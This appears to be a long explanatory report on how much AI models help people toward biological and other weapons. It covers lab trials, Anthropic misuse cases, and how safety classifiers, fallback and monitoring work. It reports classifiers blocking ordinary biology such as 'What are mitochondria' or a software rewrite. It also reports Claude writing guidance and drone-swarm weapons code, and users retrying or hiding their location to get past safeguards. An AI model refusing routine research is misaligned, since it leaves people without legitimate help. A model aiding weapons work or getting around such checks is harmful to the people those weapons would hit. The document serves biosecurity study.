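Researchers also write down in advance which outcome is the main result. Otherwise, with five tasks and several definitions of success, they could report whichever comparison came out best. They also decide beforehand how to treat people who drop out. Counting dropouts as failures prevents a group from looking better just because its weakest members left.

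### The planning studies of January 2024

Trials by RAND and OpenAI in January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift, but both tested planning on paper. RAND's participants tried to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only group's plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other scored slightly higher. The models were public versions whose refusals hindered participants, so the study partly measured the effect of the safeguards.

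OpenAI avoided this by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. It randomly assigned its 50 biologists, and separately its 50 students, to either a group with this model or a control group with only the internet. Students with the model scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than students without it. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 showed that both results are now out of date.

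### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and was run by Active Site, a research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices worked in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

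The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. They could also use everything available to the 76 people in the control group, such as search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Nobody could ask another person for help, even by email.

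Staff gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. Together, the tasks modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants also did not use the product of one task in the next.

Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work before scientists assessed it. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, but they still didn't know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either.

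The trial's main outcome, set before it began, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed all three.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
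| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it leaves out the dropouts and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

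The AI group did better than the control group on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome, completing the core tasks. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so completing the core tasks required passing both cloning and virus production. The AI group had 26 successes at those two tasks and the control group had 23, but four people in the AI group passed both, compared with five in the control group. If one more person in the AI group and one fewer in the control group had passed both, the AI group would have finished ahead.

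Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last one in the cloning task. This suggests that the models helped people get started and get further. However, it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

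The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for the tasks' difficulty and each person's skill. It estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. Even so, the interval's upper limit makes a three- or fourfold gain on a typical task unlikely for models of that generation.

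### What nine successes can rule out

News of a trial with "no significant difference" easily becomes news that AI doesn't help. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. The difference between 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 is −1.4 percentage points, and a simple formula gives its standard error:

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, on either side of the estimate, from roughly −9 to +6 points. This formula is unreliable with only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues used a method that is more reliable for small counts, which gives −9.9 to +6.9.

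Doubling the control group's success rate would have meant a rise of 6.6 percentage points, which is just outside the rough interval and just inside the better one. As a ratio, the published interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out either a doubling of novices' success rate or a fall of three-quarters.

The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

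The result did count against the larger effects that many people expected. Before it came out, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

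The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate, when they imagined a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. They thought the risk would rise by less than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one barrier among several and some outbreaks are accidents.

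The control group's results are mixed evidence on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier to novices. More than half of the group learned cell culture from the internet in eight weeks, although the researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. This supports the view that basic techniques are quick to pick up. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and supplies.

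### Where the AI group went wrong

In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the cloning task, using the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the hands-on step of their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, but only 20% of the 60 who had requested materials. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out.

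Choosing a plan is computer work, where a language model ought to be most useful, but the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice on it, especially when the question was badly worded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

Any estimate of how much better the AI group would have done is guesswork. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have passed, or 32%, compared with 18% of the control group. This is probably too optimistic, because people who accepted a bad plan may also have been less skilled at lab work. It also covers only one task, and a better plan for cloning would not have helped anyone whose virus production failed.

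### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research laboratory, ran a much smaller trial with ten of its own staff, none of whom had worked in a wet lab (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Five were given the internet, and the other five were given the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The three-day task involved getting harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin.

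Three of the five people with AI completed the task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. If AI made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded either way, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in four.

The later results are harder to interpret because experts helped participants who were stuck, and people who had failed could try again. The paper's text is also inconsistent about how many more people in the control group then succeeded. Its table of results shows that three people in the control group and four in the AI group finished within two attempts. Laboratory analysis confirmed the product for two of the three and three of the four. The task was too easy to reveal much about uplift, although the experts' help makes it hard to know how easy it was.

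Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the numbers are weak evidence and argue that such studies should focus on how people use a model. While designing the study, they tried a voice and video version of ChatGPT, which repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

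They also recommend dividing a task into parts that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous part. The Active Site trial would have benefited from doing more of this. Participants who never mastered cell culture could not attempt virus production, so there was no way to learn whether a model would have helped them with it.

### The computer-based study

The clearest evidence of uplift for novices comes from work done entirely on a computer. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

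They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The effect is large on either measure, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect. The novices with AI still got more than 80% of the answers wrong.

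On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The largest gain came on a coding task, where novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Both groups had received the key paper for that exercise, so the model's ability to find papers was of little help. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

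The study has weaknesses that the narrow interval doesn't reflect. Only ten people, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, in a non-random order. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the coding and design tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices would lack. The comparison with experts may also make the novices look better than they should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

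Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But several of the problem sets covered general biology, and there would have been little reason to block those questions, so the figure is poor evidence of whether safeguards would stop someone asking for help with a weapon.

### Why results on paper and at the bench differ

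Both studies used the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that novices can submit a model's answer on a written test but have to do the work with living cells themselves. On most of the tests in the computer-based study, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using AI, so many participants would have done better by copying its answers.

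Novices in the lab also have to know what to ask and recognise when the reply is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the models had no images of their cells or equipment to assess. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

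The two kinds of study also measure success differently. A written test gives credit for each right answer, while the main outcome in the laboratory required a long series of steps to go right. When Hong and colleagues counted steps, the AI group was ahead almost throughout. Some of the difference between the written and laboratory results therefore comes from how success was measured.

Inexperience may not be the whole reason either. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that professional researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

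However, a machine can do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on one of the problem sets that Zhang and colleagues used, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA by following them. A novice would still need access to such a robot and the knowledge to set it up.

### What the proxy tasks leave out

Active Site gave its participants a safe, fully stocked laboratory. An attacker would have to find or build one, get materials past suppliers' checks, and keep the work secret. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the virus in the trial is generally considered easier to make than influenza, and that it can't replicate naturally. The participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, or produce something in large quantities and spread it. So the share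 of participants who completed the core tasks is probably higher than the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus in the same time.

Other features of the trial may lead it to understate how much a model could help an attacker. A determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, spend months learning to use a model well, and ask other people for help. Attackers are also self-selected, and those who persist may be more capable than the average volunteer. The average effect in a trial could be small even if a model helped a few people a great deal.

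None of this determines whether the trial overstates or understates uplift. A proxy can make the work too easy for both groups and leave the ratio between their results unchanged. The trial could understate uplift if a model is especially useful for the parts the proxy leaves out, such as planning a whole project or deciding what equipment to buy. It could overstate uplift if those parts depend on money, access and secrecy, because a model would then help less with them than with lab work.

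### The wait for a trial of 2026 models

No one has yet reported results from a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review of the evidence still relied on the laboratory trial from mid-2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters before any repeat of that trial. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many participants had started with a plan that could not work.

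Newer tests of the models themselves have come out faster than human trials. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, though no novice takes part. A better score would show that the advice had improved, but testing whether novices would follow it successfully requires a human trial.

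The delay comes largely from the time such trials take. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That is similar to the cost of a major biology benchmark, and finding people who can run such a trial is harder than funding it.

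The METR article proposes two large trials a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. Developers would prepare safeguards before trial results showed a need for them, and tighten them if the results did. This works only if developers can still change the safeguards after release. If people have already downloaded a model, results that arrive six months later come too late for the developer to tighten the safeguards on those copies.

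## Whether AI helps scientists and state programmes

A trained scientist may need help with only one or two parts of a biological weapons project, while a beginner needs help with all of them. A biologist with a working laboratory can get stuck on an unfamiliar technique or a result they can't explain, and an AI model can sometimes solve such problems in an afternoon. Some people who study the risk therefore worry more about AI helping scientists, and the states that employ them, than about it helping beginners.

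### Why training may matter more

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose a project has five stages that must all succeed. A trained scientist has an 80% chance at each of four stages but only 5% at the fifth, which lies outside their field. Their overall chance is 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 2%. A science graduate without laboratory training has a 10% chance at each of the four stages and the same 5% at the fifth, so their overall chance is 5 in a million.

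Now suppose a model raises the chance of success at the fifth stage to 25% for both. Their overall chances each increase fivefold, but the scientist's rises by about 8 percentage points, to 10%, while the graduate's rises by only 20 in a million. The model would cause as many extra successes among graduates as among scientists only if about 4,000 graduates tried for every scientist who did.

Trained people can also get better results from the same model. Anthropic found in its chemical tests of Claude Mythos 5 that the model performed better the more expertise the user had. Trained people also catch more of a model's mistakes.

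If models help partly trained people first, trials with beginners give developers a late warning. A model could get graduate students past particular obstacles long before it could get a novice through a whole project.

The usual reply is that trained people are few and have other means. In estimating epidemic risk, Righetti counted about 130 science and engineering graduates for every laboratory biologist with a doctorate. That is far fewer than 4,000, so if both groups were equally likely to try, the scientists would still account for more of the added risk. But the figure of 4,000 assumes that the scientist has an 80% chance of success at each of the other four stages. If that chance were 30%, 81 graduates would be enough to match one scientist, and the graduates would account for more of the added risk.

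Scientists can also ask a colleague, hire a consultant or read more widely. If a colleague could have raised the scientist's chance at the fifth stage to 20%, the model would add about 2 percentage points to the overall chance instead of 8. Asking a colleague is harder for someone working in secret, because the colleague may wonder why they are asking.

States can recruit the specialists they lack, and Chan and colleagues expect AI to add only a little to states' existing abilities. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange said that people already make materials much stronger than anything in nature, and he fears that AI could help even a state like Russia build weapons worse than anyone has seen. On this view, a state would gain a more harmful weapon rather than a better chance of making a known one.

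US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and Anthropic warns that frontier models could speed these up. Anthropic said that a determined, well-resourced state with such a programme could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority.

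### Trials with trained scientists

Anthropic has tested trained scientists on planning and writing. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5, it asked experts to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus that was already in the scientific literature. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card, reports that people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

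Opus 4.6 is newer than the other Opus model but did worse, so a difference of about one failure may be due to chance or to who took part. Average scores in the trial ranged from 0.27 for a control group without the model to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The gap between those scores does not measure how much the model helped anyone, because the higher score is the model's own.

In a second trial, biologists with doctorates were asked to devise scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Every plan had critical shortcomings, including those that models produced as agents. But specialists who red-teamed the model consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". This fits the view that trained people gain more, but the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the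 specialists might have written good plans without it.

Mythos Preview's main weakness, like that of the later Mythos models, was a lack of new ideas. It also overcomplicated designs and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

At that time, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that this wording, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make skilled people generally more productive. It reserved the threshold for models that make a much larger difference.

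To assess Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring materials and producing the agent. All five chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The uplift estimates were the participants' own impressions, and Anthropic describes no comparison teams working without the model.

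The chemistry trial did have a control group. Seven chemists with doctorates worked alone with Mythos 5, and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the three, and participants mostly rated the help as moderate. With so few people, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. Testers also complained that the model presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. They could tell which only by working the figures out again, which a trained chemist is much more likely to be able to do than an untrained person.

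Speed may be the largest benefit for experts. In the crop exercise with Mythos 5, two-person teams did work in 16 hours that graders thought would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Counting both people's time, that is about 18 times faster, but nobody did the task without AI to check the estimate. The exercise also covered only planning. In a three-year project with about 750 working days, saving 70 days on the plan would shorten the project by less than a tenth, unless the team had to plan again after each failed experiment.

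The later model, Mythos 5.1, didn't extend these gains much. Anthropic reports that biologists who had red-teamed both models rated it as no more helpful than Mythos 5.

No published wet-lab trial of AI appears to have used expert participants. The closest evidence is the finding by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that AI helps professional researchers less in the laboratory.

Such a trial is hard to design because experts differ so much. If one group included two people with twenty years' experience, they could hide the effect of the model. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance on two tasks of similar difficulty, one done with AI and one without. Half would start with AI, in case people improve with practice. Since experts would complete most tasks anyway, the useful measure would often be how long they took.

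### AI agents that run biological tools

Biosecurity researchers used to think that language models helped beginners and biological AI tools helped experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents are blurring this division. An agent is a language model that can write code, run programs and carry out long series of steps.

To use a biological AI tool, a person normally has to choose the right one, install it, prepare the data, run it and interpret the output. AI agents can now do some of this work, so people with less training can use the tools. Experts can use agents to generate and test far more designs than before.

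RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents manage the early steps by asking seven models which tool to use. When a question named the function, such as designing a protein, many of the models scored about 80%. All seven did worse when they had to work out from a research scenario which function they needed. Refusals were common in the scenarios but explain only part of the drop, since models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

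The RAND team then gave agents simple tasks that used two tools, one that designs proteins and one that makes predictions about viral proteins. The agents could operate both, but most could not do so consistently, and their success depended on the protein. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised.

Lee and colleagues added biological detail to some of the requests to imitate more knowledgeable users, but this did not reliably help. Anthropic found that expert users do get more from a model, but the obstacles there were different. Knowing more biology helps someone spot a flaw in a plan but doesn't stop an agent from mishandling a data file.

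Righetti and colleagues report that Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to retrain a published biological model in a weekend. They believe the agent made the job considerably easier, but they had no comparison group, and few people have Lukosiute's engineering experience.

Agents might also help people build new biological tools, though better coding may not be enough. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. If a harmful tool needed new data on that scale, an agent's programming skill would save only a small part of the cost. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong bottleneck but are unsure, because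 some narrow tasks may need little of it.

The user also has to understand what the tool produces. A Transformer journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience could not follow one set of results. Claude could have explained the terms, but the journalist thought using the information would take an exhausting amount of effort. An agent's help with biological tools is therefore probably most useful to someone who already knows which results are promising and has a laboratory to test them in.

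### Five biological cases

Developers can also study how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

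| Research | Why it concerned Anthropic | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain | The work could make the virus spread more easily, and a military institute was to carry it out | None with the original grant application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The plan involved a virus with pandemic potential, and the group probably had samples | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
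| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A state-linked laboratory planned work with live viruses | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | Some of the molecules could lead to paralysing agents, and the state supported the work | Help with building the catalogue and with software to optimise the molecules |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly for medical purposes | The researcher wanted official progress reports to leave the toxins' identities vague | Help with computational design and with writing the reports |

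Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited help over several weeks and thousands of messages. Safety classifiers had confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology, and the research plan was at a very early stage.

Claude Opus 5 gave more substantial help in the poxvirus case, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and a plan for what to do if parts of the experiment failed. But the grant application proposed to weaken the virus by removing a gene, and a laboratory would still have had to win the funding and do the work. Anthropic included the case because the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect.

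Anthropic's classifiers did little to hinder the two toxin projects, and the company sees this as a reason to offer such abilities only through trusted access.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. In the dual-use cases it has seen, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

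### Whether the cases point to weapons programmes

News coverage emphasised weapons more than the evidence supported. Despite its headline, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic chose caution because missing malicious work could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

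Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, went further in a newsletter of 10 September 2026. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the research concerned pathogens that already threaten public health somewhere in the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military institute's involvement isn't conclusive either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that could harm its troops. Koblentz said it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme.

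To judge that, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded and controlled the institution, and whether other evidence pointed to an active weapons programme in the country. Some of the scientists hid their identity or location to get access to Claude. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable may just want the best tools. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate research.

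This objection is convincing for the poxvirus and venom cases, where the stated aims were to weaken a virus and to find new medicines. It is less convincing for the researcher who wanted the toxins' identities kept vague in reports to a national programme. Wanting to use Claude from a blocked country would not explain that, although commercial secrecy might.

Anthropic points out that scientists can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A scientist's honest medical aim therefore doesn't prove that the institution is innocent. But the same could be true of almost any state-funded biology laboratory, so this is no reason to suspect these five in particular.

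Anthropic draws a narrower conclusion than some of the coverage does. It takes the cases as evidence that states of concern support significant dual-use research and that scientists doing this research use Claude, but not as a sign that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. Most of this conclusion is compatible with Koblentz's objection, because a model can speed up the research whether or not a weapons programme benefits.

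### Six conventional-weapons cases

The purpose is much clearer in most of the six conventional-weapons cases in the same report. Anthropic found three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

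A team in Russia, probably freelancers, wrote software for a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In China, one user drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another worked through 12 versions of software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

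The remaining two cases involved no weapons design. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for goods with both military and civilian uses. A defence-intelligence writer in China gathered public information about microwave weapons and the companies that make their parts.

The people developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly added labour, writing and checking code or documents that would otherwise have needed more staff. In the torpedo case, Anthropic judged that this had shortened the development time. Anthropic has no evidence that the group in Yemen ever fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation software that would keep working without Claude.

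AI uplift is more direct for weapons software than for biology. Guidance software is part of the weapon, so an engineer can load a model's code onto a device and test it the same day. A biologist has to apply a model's advice to living material, and much of the difficulty lies in that work. The rocket's failure shows that weapons software also has to work in the physical world, but the rocket's developers could ask the model for a correction and try again quickly.

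Anthropic's new evaluations test whether models can find people from fragments of information and engineer drones to hit a moving target. The company reports consistent progress from model to model. It has also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### What monitoring adds to testing

Monitoring can provide evidence of how many people try, which tests cannot, but the estimate depends on how much the monitoring misses. If the 30-day sweep caught half of the relevant research efforts on Anthropic's platform, the true number was about 70; if it caught a tenth, the number was about 350. Neither figure includes scientists who used another company's model or ran an open-weight one on their own computers.

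The scientists in these cases asked models for help with grant applications, data analysis and progress reports. These tasks are unlike the questions in a virology test, so a model could save a research group months of work without a matching rise in its test scores.

However, monitoring can easily understate what a model could do. The people in these cases mostly had to work with safeguards that testers remove. The bird flu researcher got limited help partly because the stronger models were blocked, so the case provides little evidence of how much those models would have helped. None of the biological or conventional-weapons cases involved a Mythos-class model, although Anthropic's strongest evidence of expert uplift comes from that class.

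Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical of misuse. People who state a harmful aim openly are easier to catch than people who say the same work is for medicine. Detected cases therefore tend to overrepresent careless users, who are probably not the most capable.

Above all, monitoring has no control group. Nobody knows how good the poxvirus application would have been without Opus 5, or how long it would have taken. The applicant may have saved a few weeks of writing or may have received a hypothesis they would never have thought of. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning virologists to write a harmless grant application with or without a model. Reviewers would then score the applications without knowing which had involved AI. The trial would need no laboratory and would measure the kind of help that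 scientists in these cases sought.

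## Whether safeguards can separate dangerous requests from ordinary research

Most of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases asked for help that any researcher might want. A safeguard has to allow or block such requests, usually within seconds and without information about who is asking. It can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one (a false positive). A stricter safeguard usually misses fewer dangerous requests but produces more false positives. Improving accuracy can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes longer than making the safeguard stricter.

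### How the layers work

The innermost layer of safeguards is the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Some also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model can provide less of it. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts such safeguards by function. It doesn't recommend any combination of them, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to new kinds of attack.

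A safety classifier is a small AI system separate from the main model. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which biology content to allow or block, and trains the classifier on examples developed from those rules. The classifier can therefore classify requests that no rule specifically covers, but its accuracy is limited by the quality of the rules and examples. Anthropic also has it block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

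Some classifiers work in two stages to save computation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5, where a simple detector checks the model's internal activity on every request. Anything it flags goes to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. The safeguards cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a flag may be unrelated to what the user typed.

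When a safeguard flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. On Claude Fable 5, a flagged prompt never reaches the stronger model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fortune (2026) reported that users see a notice when this happens. Fallback makes false positives less harmful because the user still gets an answer. It is safe only if the weaker model can't give much help with a weapon or has safeguards of its own.

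Account monitoring covers more than individual requests. In the chikungunya grant application case, a classifier had already blocked the request, but its content and the link to a military institute together led Anthropic to investigate further. Such investigations require stored conversations, and everyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions from the model because of this requirement.

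### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
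| Flagged | 95 | About 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 9,950,000 |

Only about 1 in 527 flagged requests is malicious, but the classifier is still useful because the rate among all requests is 1 in 100,000. To make half of its flags correct while still catching 95 malicious requests, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.001%.

The company's response to an alarm therefore matters a lot. It could reasonably send 50,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, but not ban 50,000 users. Having a person review each alarm for ten minutes would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person.

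A second check can reduce the number of flagged requests. If it flags 95% of the malicious requests that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones, about 90 malicious and 1,000 harmless requests remain, and one alarm in 12 is correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two classifiers that read the same words may well both wrongly flag the same question from a vaccine laboratory, whereas information about the account could provide new evidence.

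The 95% detection rate also applies to a single request, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. They would also set off 19 alarms on average, so it helps to count alarms by account. An honest virologist might set off just as many, however, so the company can use the count to choose which accounts to review, but not to conclude that a user is dangerous.

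### Fable 5's classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it no longer trusted a narrow classifier to contain the risk. Silicon Canals reported on tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the model passed biology questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. These included "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer.

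A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier in Anthropic's coding tool was triggered when the researcher had typed only "Hello". Silicon Canals gives no cause. If the classifier also read project files or other background material, as the checks on Opus 5 do, the researcher's files on disease could have triggered it.

Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and wanted Fable's help to rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the detailed request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already rewritten several other programs fairly smoothly with Opus models, so the false positive didn't make the work impossible, but Patro lost any improvement the new model might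 have brought.

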